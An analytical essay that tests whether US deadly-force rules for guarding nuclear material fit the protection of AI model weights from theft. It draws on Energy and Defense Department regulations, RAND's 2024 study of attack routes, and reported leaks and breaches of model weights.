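# Why deadly-force rules against theft fit AI model weights poorly

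## What do deadly-force rules for guarded property say, and what do they assume?

Deadly force is force likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. Federal guards in the United States may ordinarily use it only to protect people in imminent danger. A few federal rules also allow it against the theft of nuclear weapons, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them, and a small number of other military assets, including missiles and explosives.

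Such a rule can make sense for a physical object because stopping the thief can prevent the loss. A thief who takes a canister of plutonium from a vault has to get it through a door, across a yard and out of a gate, and a guard who stops the thief at the gate keeps the plutonium on the site. Someone who copies a file from a server in the same building may be in another country, and the server still holds the file. If an arrest follows a month later, nobody can be sure how many further copies exist.

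The file holds the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to input. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, calls protecting weights a national security requirement as well as a commercial one. The nuclear rules are an obvious precedent for guarding something that a foreign state might want to steal. Whether the precedent fits depends on what the rules permit and what must be true of an asset for shooting a thief to protect it.

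### What model weights are and why someone would steal them

In storage, an AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Anyone who has the weights, enough computing power and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure weights, noted that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might infer it from the weights' structure.

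Weights are worth stealing because using them costs far less than producing them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which were leading models at the time. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *CloakLM* makes the same point about competitors, who could serve a stolen model to their own customers at negligible extra cost.

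A rival state could steal a model to save development time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage. It also points to buyers or thieves who want the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but many of these safeguards are in the weights themselves, so anyone who has the file can remove them and pass on the altered version. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that gives a legitimate developer reason to be careful.

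It is hard to say how often anyone has tried to steal model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. That is limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time.

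Where the weights are stored depends on how the developer is using them. A separate RAND report, on protecting research insights, says a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, whereas the know-how behind them is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights stored this way are somewhat like property in a vault. But *CloakLM* describes models in service as spread over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, with the same file staying in place, unchanged, through millions of requests. A commercial model has to be online to earn anything, as RAND noted in its 2024 study, and this limits how far its owner can isolate it.

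### The Energy Department's rule

The Department of Energy is responsible for the plants and laboratories that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. The armed guards who defend these sites, known in the regulations as protective force officers, work for the department or its contractors. Their authority to use deadly force comes from a single section, 10 CFR 1047.7, of the federal regulation *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*.

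Under the section, deadly force is justifiable only in "extreme necessity, when all lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be employed". The guard must also be in at least one of five circumstances. One is that the guard reasonably believes he or she is in imminent danger of death or serious harm. Another is that the guard reasonably believes he or she needs to prevent a serious offence that puts other people in such danger. The section's example of such an offence is blowing up an occupied building.

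Two more provisions concern property. A guard may use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorised control of a nuclear weapon or nuclear explosive device. The same applies to special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain enriched uranium, but only if it is in an area of a fixed site, or in a shipment, where the guard knows or reasonably believes there is a "Category II" amount or more. Category II is the second highest of the department's four categories, so a laboratory sample would not qualify.

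Finally, a guard may use deadly force to catch an escaping person whom the guard reasonably believes to have committed one of the offences just described, including the theft of nuclear material. The thief need not be armed because, according to a footnote, the department considers all these offences to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm. The rule separately covers anyone who escapes with a weapon or explosive, or who otherwise shows that they pose a serious threat unless caught at once. Before firing, the guard must give a warning, such as an order to halt, if that is feasible, but may not fire warning shots.

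### The Defense Department's directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 5210.56, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016), applies to military and civilian staff who do security, police or counterintelligence work, and to armed contractors. It does not apply to military operations under rules of engagement. The department last amended it in November 2020. In 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's list of current directives, still showed that version.

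Paragraph 3.4.e's rules on deadly force start, as the Energy Department's do, from a reasonable belief that someone poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. Staff should use less force if it could be expected to achieve the same result without unreasonable extra danger. The paragraph then lists particular circumstances, two of which concern theft. Staff may use deadly force against the "actual theft or sabotage" of assets vital to national security or of inherently dangerous property.

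The glossary defines an asset vital to national security as property that the President has designated after determining that its theft or sabotage would both seriously jeopardise a national defence mission and create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. Importance to defence is therefore not enough. The examples are nuclear weapons, nuclear command facilities, special nuclear material, and restricted areas containing such things as strategic operational assets or "sensitive codes", a phrase that might cover information. Inherently dangerous property is property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious harm in the wrong hands, and the commander on the scene decides what qualifies. Examples include portable missiles, ammunition, explosives, chemical agents, dangerous pathogens and, again, special nuclear material.

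Two neighbouring provisions show how narrow the theft clauses are. Under the directive, staff may also use deadly force to protect national critical infrastructure, meaning public utilities and similar facilities that the President has designated, but only against sabotage or destruction, not theft. To prevent the destruction of the department's ordinary property, such as a parked truck, staff may use less than deadly force, like a baton or pepper spray.

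The directive is also stricter than the Energy Department's rules about shooting people who are running away. Its escape clause requires probable cause to believe both that the person's offence involved inflicting or threatening serious injury or death, and that the escape would put people nearby at risk. The clause probably wouldn't permit shooting an unarmed thief who drops a stolen missile and runs. Another provision forbids firing merely to disable a moving vehicle that threatens nobody. The directive leaves to judgement how that provision fits with the theft clause when the vehicle is carrying the stolen missile.

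### Five situations from 1988

Private companies also hold nuclear material, under licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In October 1988 the commission's staff sent Generic Letter 88-19, *Use of Deadly Force by Licensee Guards* (1988), to companies with a "formula quantity" of weapons-usable material. This is a weighted measure under which about two kilograms of plutonium qualifies. The letter followed a 1986 study that compared the commission's protection of such material with the Energy Department's.

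The letter begins from a general test, already part of the commission's regulations. Deadly force is justified when a guard could reasonably believe it necessary to counter an immediate threat of death or severe injury to the guard, to others in the facility or to members of the public. The staff then described at least five situations that would meet the test:

1. a determined and violent assault on a facility or a shipment;
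2. visibly armed intruders who have got into the protected area unnoticed and are trying to break through to the material, ignoring challenges and warnings;
3. intruders, possibly without firearms, who are placing explosives near a vault or building that holds the material and will not stop when warned;
4. visibly armed intruders who enter the protected area and ignore challenges and warnings;
5. visibly armed people who stop, or try to stop, a vehicle carrying the material and ignore challenges and warnings.

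In such cases, the letter adds, guards do not have to leave cover or wait for the other side to fire first.

The letter's title refers to preventing theft, but all five situations involve a violent assault, visible weapons or explosives. None involves an employee simply walking towards the exit with plutonium in a lunch bag. The list is open-ended ("at least five"), and a guard might argue that plutonium on its way to an unknown buyer is an immediate threat to the public. Still, the staff's clear cases are ones in which the thief would be dangerous even if there were nothing to steal. The Energy Department's wording, on its face, would allow deadly force against the employee with the lunch bag if the quantity were large enough and lesser force would not be enough to stop the theft.

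### The six assumptions

None of these texts explains why force against a thief should work. For plutonium, the reason is too obvious to need stating. But the wording makes sense only if the asset meets certain conditions, which can be reconstructed under six headings: place, removal, detection, interruption, recovery and danger. These headings are an analysis of the rules and don't appear in any regulation.

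The *place* assumption is that the asset is where the guards are. The Energy Department's rule comes closest to stating it, since the clause on nuclear material applies to an area or shipment where the guard knows or reasonably believes the material to be present. Plutonium easily meets this assumption because it is in one location at a time and its owner can know where. A federal rule requires holders of large amounts of weapons-usable material to have an accounting system whose objectives include ongoing confirmation that the material is in its assigned locations. Guards can also accompany the material when it is moved.

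*Removal* means that the thief must carry the asset past the guards, as stealing any physical object requires. This gives the defender a great advantage, because a site has few exits and the guards can choose which to watch. Plutonium is a dense, radioactive metal that someone has to physically move across a boundary, and radiation monitors at the exits can detect it. A thief also gains little by taking a small amount, because a bomb needs kilograms. The quantity threshold in the Energy Department's rule reflects this. The removal assumption applies only to theft. Sabotage doesn't require anyone to carry anything out, and neither does "unauthorised control", which would cover a group that seized a vault and stayed inside it.

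*Detection* means that someone can notice the taking while it is happening. A guard has to form a reasonable belief on the spot, and the Defense Department's word "actual" seems to rule out shooting on a suspicion that a theft may come later. The 1988 letter always describes something a guard can see: weapons, explosives, or a person who keeps walking after an order to stop. A theft of plutonium can also be noticed, because a stolen canister leaves a gap on the shelf. The accounting rule's objectives include promptly investigating anomalies and detecting, in a timely way, a possible abrupt loss of five "formula kilograms" or more from a single process.

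Plutonium probably meets this assumption less well than the others. An employee who took a few grams a week would stay below the threshold for an abrupt loss, and by the time an inventory shows that material is missing, it may already be off the site. Alarms and exit monitors therefore have to detect the theft before the material leaves. They have a good chance of detecting a sudden theft of enough metal to make a weapon, which is the case the rules are mainly written for.

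*Interruption* means that stopping the person stops the loss. It follows from the word "necessary" in the Energy Department's rule. Force is necessary to prevent a theft only if nothing milder would prevent it and the force would. The rule spells out the first condition, requiring that lesser means have failed or be unusable, but it assumes the second. That assumption is reasonable for plutonium, because if guards stop a thief at the fence, the canister stops there too. If an accomplice picks it up, the guards have another person to stop but still only one object to protect. But where stopping the thief would not change the loss, force could not be necessary to prevent the theft, however grave the theft might be.

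Guards protect property mostly by deterrence, as a defender of armed protection could point out, and a shooting is surely the rarest way they succeed. But deterrence also depends on a thief having to come to the site to remove the property, because people who don't expect to meet the guards have no reason to fear them.

*Recovery* means that catching the thief undoes the loss. The Energy Department's escape clause relies on it most. The clause allows deadly force to stop a thief who is already over the fence, when prevention in the strict sense has failed. Part of the reason must be that the thief either has the plutonium or can lead investigators to it. Once plutonium is recovered, nobody else has it, and an inventory can confirm that all of it came back. Even partial recovery helps, because a group left with half the metal may have too little for a weapon. One of the accounting rule's five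 objectives is to provide timely information that helps recover lost material.

*Danger* means that the loss threatens lives. The Energy Department's footnote explicitly states this for every offence on the list, and both of the Defense Department's definitions include an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm. In the directive's glossary, "imminent" describes a level of certainty that something is ready to happen, which depends more on circumstances than on a fixed period. Plutonium in the hands of someone who stole it at gunpoint therefore plausibly qualifies, even though turning it into a bomb would take time.

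Two other federal rules require a danger to people before guards may use deadly force, even when the property is valuable or strategically important. The Department of Energy's guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of crude oil, may use deadly force to protect themselves or others at the site from an imminent threat of death or serious harm. Their rule, printed in FindLaw's *Exercise of arrest authority*, does not mention protecting the oil as a justification. NASA's guards, under the eCFR's *Use of deadly force*, must likewise reasonably believe that a person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, although some of what they protect is irreplaceable.

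Apart from danger, the oil in the petroleum reserve meets the assumptions fairly well. It sits in known places, a thief would have to haul it away in bulk, somebody would notice the tankers, and stopping a tanker would save the oil. Guards could protect it very effectively by force, but the law does not let them use deadly force because the loss of some oil kills nobody. The assumptions about place, removal, detection, interruption and recovery concern whether force works, while the assumption about danger concerns whether the stakes could justify it. An asset can meet one kind of assumption without meeting the other. The opposite case to oil would be something whose loss might kill many people but which a thief could take from far away, unseen, without depriving the owner of it. It would meet the assumption of danger but none of the others.

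The expected number of lives saved by shooting a thief is *d* × *H*, where *H* is the expected number of deaths from a successful theft and *d* is the amount by which shooting lowers the chance that the theft succeeds. The assumption about danger determines *H*, and the other five determine *d*. For a canister at the gate, *d* might be 0.9 and *H* might be 1,000, which gives 900 lives saved. If the thief has already sent a copy abroad, *d* is close to zero and so is the product, even if the stakes are described in more alarming terms.

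The formula also implies that a small *d* can matter when *H* is very large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a million deaths is worth as much as the certainty of averting a thousand. A poor fit with one of the five assumptions is therefore not enough to dismiss armed protection. That judgment depends on how far *d* falls when the assumptions fail together, and on whether some cheaper or gentler measure would lower the chance of theft by more. The rules, however, do not work by expected value. They require extreme necessity, or at least that lesser force would not be enough, and that standard is harder to meet with a one-in-a-thousand chance than the multiplication suggests.

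## Which of these assumptions fail when the asset can be copied?

### Place

If a company divides its plutonium evenly among ten vaults, a thief who empties one takes a tenth of it. But a thief who gets into any one of ten data centres holding a developer's weights can take the whole model, because each has a complete copy. Guards would have to protect all ten sites equally well, and an eleventh would give them another site to protect without making the others less attractive to thieves.

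Developers have commercial reasons to keep adding sites, because a popular model has to run on many machines at once. Many of these machines are rented, so the owner of the weights may not employ the guards at any of the buildings. In October 2026, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and reached the machines through the provider (Greig 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Because the machines were hosted elsewhere, guards at Fireworks's own offices would not have been there to protect them.

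The assumption that the asset is in one place fails more badly for some developers than for others. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out its full weights, so a developer could keep readable copies on only a few machines. A newly trained model that is not yet in service might sit in a single building, so guards could at least be posted where the weights are.

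### Removal

The removal assumption fits weights less well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* lists the kinds of theft that holders of weapons-usable nuclear material must plan for, including armed assault, stealth, insiders and cyber attacks. A cyber attack can only assist a theft of plutonium, perhaps by unlocking doors or silencing alarms, because someone still has to carry the metal out. With weights, the cyber attack can be the entire theft. The copy still crosses a boundary when it leaves through a network connection, but guards at the doors cannot see it.

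It would be natural to think that plutonium is easier to guard because it is bulky. In fact a dangerous amount is quite small. The "formula quantity" in the 1988 letter is 5,000 grams or more, which the regulations compute as follows:

grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Under the definition that FindLaw reproduces, uranium-235 counts only if it comes from uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. Plutonium's mass is multiplied by 2.5, so two kilograms are enough on their own. One kilogram of plutonium and 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 would also qualify. Two kilograms of plutonium metal take up roughly 100 cubic centimetres, about the size of a pack of cards. A thief could put that in a coat pocket, though the weight and radiation would be a problem.

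Weights also take up little storage. A model's file size is its number of parameters, which here means weights, multiplied by the storage each one needs. A trillion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up 2 terabytes. Rounding each one to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts that to 0.5 terabytes, with some loss of quality. These figures are consistent with RAND's description of leading models in 2024 as reaching terabytes.

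Mixtral, an older model whose weights anyone may download, provides a check on the method. The French company Mistral released it in December 2023, and Willison's *Mixtral of experts* gives the size of the download as 87 gigabytes. The model has 47 billion parameters, according to Willison's *68 posts tagged “mistral”*. At two bytes each, the parameters should take 94 billion bytes, or 87.5 gigabytes in the binary units that many computers use, so the rule estimates the size well.

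Copying time depends on file size and connection speed. A fast portable drive or a link inside a data centre transfers about a gigabyte per second. Many offices and some homes have connections of a gigabit per second, which is an eighth as fast.

| Speed | 2 terabytes (16 bits per weight) | 0.5 terabytes (4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |

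A thief can carry the file out on an ordinary pocket-sized drive, since these hold 2 terabytes or more. But the thief can also send it over the network, and guards at the door cannot stop that.

### Detection

Accountants of nuclear material look for theft by adding what arrived to the opening stock, then subtracting what the site shipped out and the closing stock. Apart from measurement error, the result should be zero if nothing is missing, or two kilograms if someone has taken two kilograms. A design report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists detecting these "material balance discrepancies" among the basic functions of a safeguards system.

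The same sum cannot detect the copying of weights. If somebody copies a 2-terabyte file from a server during the day, the server still holds the file at night and the balance is still zero. The defender has to detect the copying itself, from records of who read the file or from the traffic leaving the building. Reading the file is not suspicious in itself, since machines load the weights whenever they start up to serve customers.

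RAND saw the file's large size as an advantage for the defender, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right if the thief copies the file quickly, since two terabytes leaving in half an hour would stand out on a server that normally sends short passages of text.

Patient thieves are harder to notice. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, describes one such case in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). From 2019, attackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers focused on more than 200 of them. Nevo says they had undetected access for about 14 months and copied very large amounts of information, and the public still does not fully know what they copied.

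A thief with 14 months could copy 2 terabytes at about 54 kilobytes per second, which is less than a typical video call uses. The 4-bit version would need a quarter of that rate. Some security plans therefore cap the total data that can leave a system, as well as watching for sudden bursts.

Plutonium is also vulnerable to slow theft, but each theft adds to the shortage, so the thief is more likely to be caught as the total grows. Copying model weights slowly creates no shortage, and the only evidence is in traffic records, which someone has to keep and check.

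Even an owner who knows about a break-in may not know what the intruder took, and a guard deciding whether to shoot needs to know within seconds. Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. In its November 9 update, the company said that the attacker had reached datasets, secrets such as access keys, and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) also reports the loss of "incomplete models". Fireworks did not report that anyone had taken a complete model, but it needed about a month and an outside security firm to establish that model weights were involved at all.

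### Interruption

Security engineers normally assess whether guards can stop a theft by dividing protection into detection, delay and response. A sensor raises the alarm, barriers slow the thief down, and guards travel to the scene. The guards succeed only if they arrive before the thief finishes.

The American military design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* says a building should be laid out so that the time a thief needs to get through all the barriers, and to move between them, equals the guards' response time. The clock starts when a sensor first detects the thief. A vault door that takes ten minutes to cut through therefore gives the guards no extra time if the only alarm is behind it.

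Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, made the calculation simple enough for a hand-held programmable calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For a site with a single sensor, the version in *EASI Model*, an appendix to a standard textbook, comes down to three probabilities:

P(interruption) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

P(D) is the chance that the sensor detects the thief, P(C) is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(R|A) is the chance that guards who receive the alarm arrive in time. If the three are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the guards interrupt 77 percent of attempts. Designers multiply this by the chance that the guards then win the fight to get the chance that the site keeps its plutonium. For a theft already under way, the previous section's *d* (the amount by which shooting lowers the chance of success) cannot exceed that result.

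An example in slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory counts time backwards from the thief's escape. The guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief needs 30 seconds to cross the open ground to the fence and 10 seconds for the last step, getting over it. The table below keeps those figures and adds three invented steps so that the thief starts at a plutonium vault.

| Thief's step | Time it takes | Time left when it begins | If the alarm sounds at that moment |
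|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the vault door | 120 seconds | 240 seconds | Guards arrive with 140 seconds to spare |
| Take the canister | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | Guards arrive with 20 seconds to spare |
| Leave the building | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | Guards are 40 seconds late |
| Cross to the fence | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | Guards are 60 seconds late |
| Climb the fence | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Guards are 90 seconds late |

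Engineers use the term "critical detection point" for the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time to catch the thief on the site. In this example, that sensor goes off as the thief gets through the vault door. If the alarm comes later, the guards can still chase the thief beyond the site, and there is still only one canister to recover.

A thief copying 2 terabytes at a gigabyte per second needs 2,000 seconds, so guards with the same 100-second response arrive before the copy finishes if the alarm sounds in the first 1,900. The 4-bit version takes 500 seconds to copy, so the alarm must sound in the first 400. On timing alone, weights look easier to protect than the canister.

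If the thief is in another country, the guards can't get there in time, however long the copying takes. P(R|A), the probability that they arrive in time after an alarm, is then zero, so even a perfect alarm doesn't help. The guards could run to the server and unplug it, but a technician can cut the connection remotely before they get there.

Deadly force is of very little use against the theft of model weights. While the file is still being copied, disconnecting the server stops the theft without hurting anyone. Once the whole copy has arrived somewhere else, shooting the thief does not delete it. The Energy Department's rule allows deadly force only when lesser means have failed or are unusable. An armed thief can hold a canister of plutonium for several minutes in which only force will get it back, whereas disconnecting the server usually stops a theft of weights at any point before it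 is complete.

A company might hesitate to disconnect its servers and take a product offline over what could be a false alarm, and a few minutes' delay could be enough to lose the 4-bit file. But if the evidence is too weak to justify interrupting service, it is surely too weak to justify killing someone. The argument is harder to make if an armed group seizes the server room and keeps the connection open. Guards would then be facing people with guns, and the ordinary rules on protecting life would apply whatever was on the servers. Someone could also cut the cable outside the room.

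Stopping a copy partway also achieves less than stopping a plutonium canister at the fence. The plutonium thief caught there has nothing, but if a technician cuts off a weights thief after 1,900 seconds, the thief already has 95 percent of the file. A model missing a twentieth of its weights probably won't run properly, but a well-resourced thief might be able to repair it with further training, or could come back for the rest, since the original will still be there.

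### Recovery

Investigators can take an inventory to confirm that all the stolen plutonium has come back, but when they seize a drive of stolen weights, they know only that they have found one copy. The drive may look the same whether or not other copies exist.

In February 2023 Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released a language model called LLaMA to researchers approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the message board 4chan soon posted a link for downloading it through BitTorrent. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The largest version, with 65 billion parameters, would take about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A gigabit connection running at full speed could download that in under 20 minutes.

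Meta appeared to respond with takedown requests, and a user's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. By then, members of 4chan said they were running the model on their own computers, where a takedown request has no effect. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model was available to anyone, anywhere in the world, and that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Their letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers soon withdrew Alpaca, but this did not remove anyone's copy of LLaMA.

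The second leak began around January 28, 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a quantised, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise a leaked copy or trace its source, but it does not bring the copy back. Mensch does not seem to have tried to get the copy back. He commented on the page, suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

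The miqu leak also shows that a compressed (quantised) copy can be valuable. Users found that the leaked model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Within days, someone else had converted the leaked file into an unquantised version and posted it. Even if Mistral had removed the original post, it would still have had to pursue a second file that a different person had posted in a different format.

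Neither company had been guarding its model closely. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving LLaMA to pretty much anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway, and that Mistral was also fairly relaxed about its model. He didn't consider either leak the kind of event RAND's study was about. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model. They are much better evidence about recovery, because the owner's earlier security makes no difference once a file is on thousands of private computers.

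A foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would probably not post them on 4chan. It would have good reason to keep the number of copies small. Investigators might in principle find them all, but they would have no way to confirm that they had. Without a public leak, the owner might not even learn of the theft.

Owners can make some kinds of stolen data worthless, such as passwords, by changing them. Notion, which makes workplace software, was one of the Fireworks customers affected by the breaches, and its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a timeline. Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion deleted everything it had on Fireworks's systems on November 4. Two days later it learned that the intruders might also have customer data, and the final dataset included customers' conversations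 with Notion's AI. Deleting the originals did not affect copies the intruders had already made, and Notion advised the affected customers to treat the data as exposed and change any passwords they had pasted into those conversations.

A stolen password stops working once the customer changes it, but a developer can't disable stolen weights this way. Even if it retrains or replaces its model, the stolen file will run exactly as before. The file loses some of its value to competitors as newer models appear, though Nevo thought a theft might still save the thief years. Newer models make very little difference to someone who wants to use the stolen one to do something terrible.

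### The drive at the gate

The comparison with plutonium works much better when an employee copies the weights onto a portable drive, makes no other copy, and walks towards the exit. The stolen copy is then in one place, much like a canister of plutonium, and has to pass the guards. They can prevent the loss by stopping the employee and taking back the drive. The similarity lasts until the employee connects the drive to something or hands it to somebody.

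Search and detention will usually be enough to stop someone from carrying out a drive, because a person who hopes to leave unnoticed has every reason to avoid a fight. The guards can lock the turnstile, hold the employee and take the drive. They don't need to know what is on it, because the site can forbid people to carry drives in or out. The Code of Federal Regulations already takes this approach at licensed nuclear sites that handle classified information, where contraband includes unauthorised electronic devices and storage media that could help with espionage, in addition to the guns, explosives and similar items covered at other sites.

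To shoot someone over a drive, a guard would need good reason to believe that it held the weights. A drive holding a trillion parameters looks and weighs the same as one full of holiday photographs, and unlike nuclear material, it gives off no radiation for an exit monitor to detect. The guard can't plug in a drive while someone is running away with it, and even plugging it in might not reveal what it holds, because a sensible thief would have encrypted the contents.

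Suppose the guard thinks there is a 50% chance that the drive holds the weights, a 50% chance that no other copy exists if it does, and a 10% chance that the person will get away unless the guard shoots. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025, compared with the 0.9 assumed earlier for the canister at the gate. If the guard's estimate about the drive is accurate, half of the people shot on that basis would not have been carrying any weights.

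A defender of armed protection could describe a stronger case. The server's records show that someone copied 2 terabytes to a drive a minute ago. A camera shows an employee pulling out the drive and running for the fence, where a car is waiting. The employee ignores every order to stop. The guard might now be 95 percent sure of what is on the drive, and 90 percent sure that only shooting will stop the escape. If the chance that this is the only copy is still one half, *d* comes to about 0.43. That is substantial, and if the theft threatened many lives, the argument for shooting would be close to the one for plutonium. But the guard would know much less about whether another copy existed, since an employee with enough access to make one copy could probably have made a second.

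The only stolen copy might still be recoverable after the thief gets past the fence. Uploading even the 4-bit version from a moving car would take about 11 hours over a mobile connection of 100 megabits per second, and the police might well catch up before then. But copying it onto a second drive takes about eight minutes at a gigabyte per second, and a thief who has done that can surrender the first drive at a roadblock and still have the model.

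## By which routes could weights be stolen, and where would a guard be present?

Armed guards are best suited to stopping an employee who is running for the fence with the only stolen copy, but thieves can choose other routes. How often a guard would be in the way depends on what those routes are and how likely each is to work. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes and estimates each one's chance of success for five kinds of attacker. The estimates are more than two years old and later evidence changes some of them, so they are best read as a baseline.

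### How RAND made its list

RAND's researchers call each route an "attack vector", meaning a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. They gathered possible vectors from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts held senior jobs at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government information security specialists, and the rest included two experts on insiders, people who misuse their authorised access.

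The list includes a route if the researchers found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that weren't public. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 routes against real targets, though not necessarily against AI companies.

RAND then asked how well each route would work for attackers with different resources. It divided attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), with attackers in each category able to do everything those in lower categories can.

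| Category | People | Time | Budget | Who this might be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
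| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal groups, OC3, even when they lack a group's money or skill, because defending well against either takes a similar investment. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

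The scores run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of carrying out the attack. Each higher score covers the next 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80 percent.

### Where a guard would meet the thief

Seven of the 38 routes involve unauthorised physical access, and only two of those are openly violent. The table gives RAND's scores for all seven and, for comparison, three other routes. The first column groups the routes by whether a guard at the site would have anyone to stop, which is not RAND's grouping.

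| Would a guard meet the thief? | Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, in a fight | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, in a fight | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Perhaps, without violence | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Perhaps, without violence | Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Perhaps, without violence | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
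| Perhaps, without violence | Defeating the physical security of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No, the device is elsewhere | Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| No intruder to meet | Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No intruder to meet | Finding and using a single "zero-day", a software flaw its maker has not yet found or fixed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
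| No intruder to meet | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Guards could help against the four routes marked "perhaps", but mainly by checking badges, searching bags and noticing people who don't belong. Someone who plants a device has not yet taken anything, and the Defense Department's directive allows deadly force only against "actual theft or sabotage". If the thief goes after a laptop in a hotel room, the company's guards won't be there.

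A guard might see a bribed employee every morning and let them in because their badge is genuine. Most of the 28 routes missing from the table also involve no intruder, though a few, such as eavesdropping, could bring someone near the building.

For criminal groups and insiders (OC3), 13 of the 38 routes score 4 or 5. The only physical route among those 13 is planting portable devices, and armed break-in scores 1. For an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency (OC4), 18 routes score 4 or 5, and an armed break-in has a 20 to 40 percent chance of success.

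Armed break-in becomes a serious option only for OC5, a top intelligence service, where it scores 4. Twenty other routes score 5 at that level. One is evading physical access controls, which the experts thought more likely to succeed than an armed break-in.

A thief who uses violence to steal weights also loses the chance to keep the theft secret. An inventory would reveal missing plutonium anyway, but the owner of the weights might never discover a theft carried out without violence.

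### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. They then debated the estimates in person at a final set of workshops.

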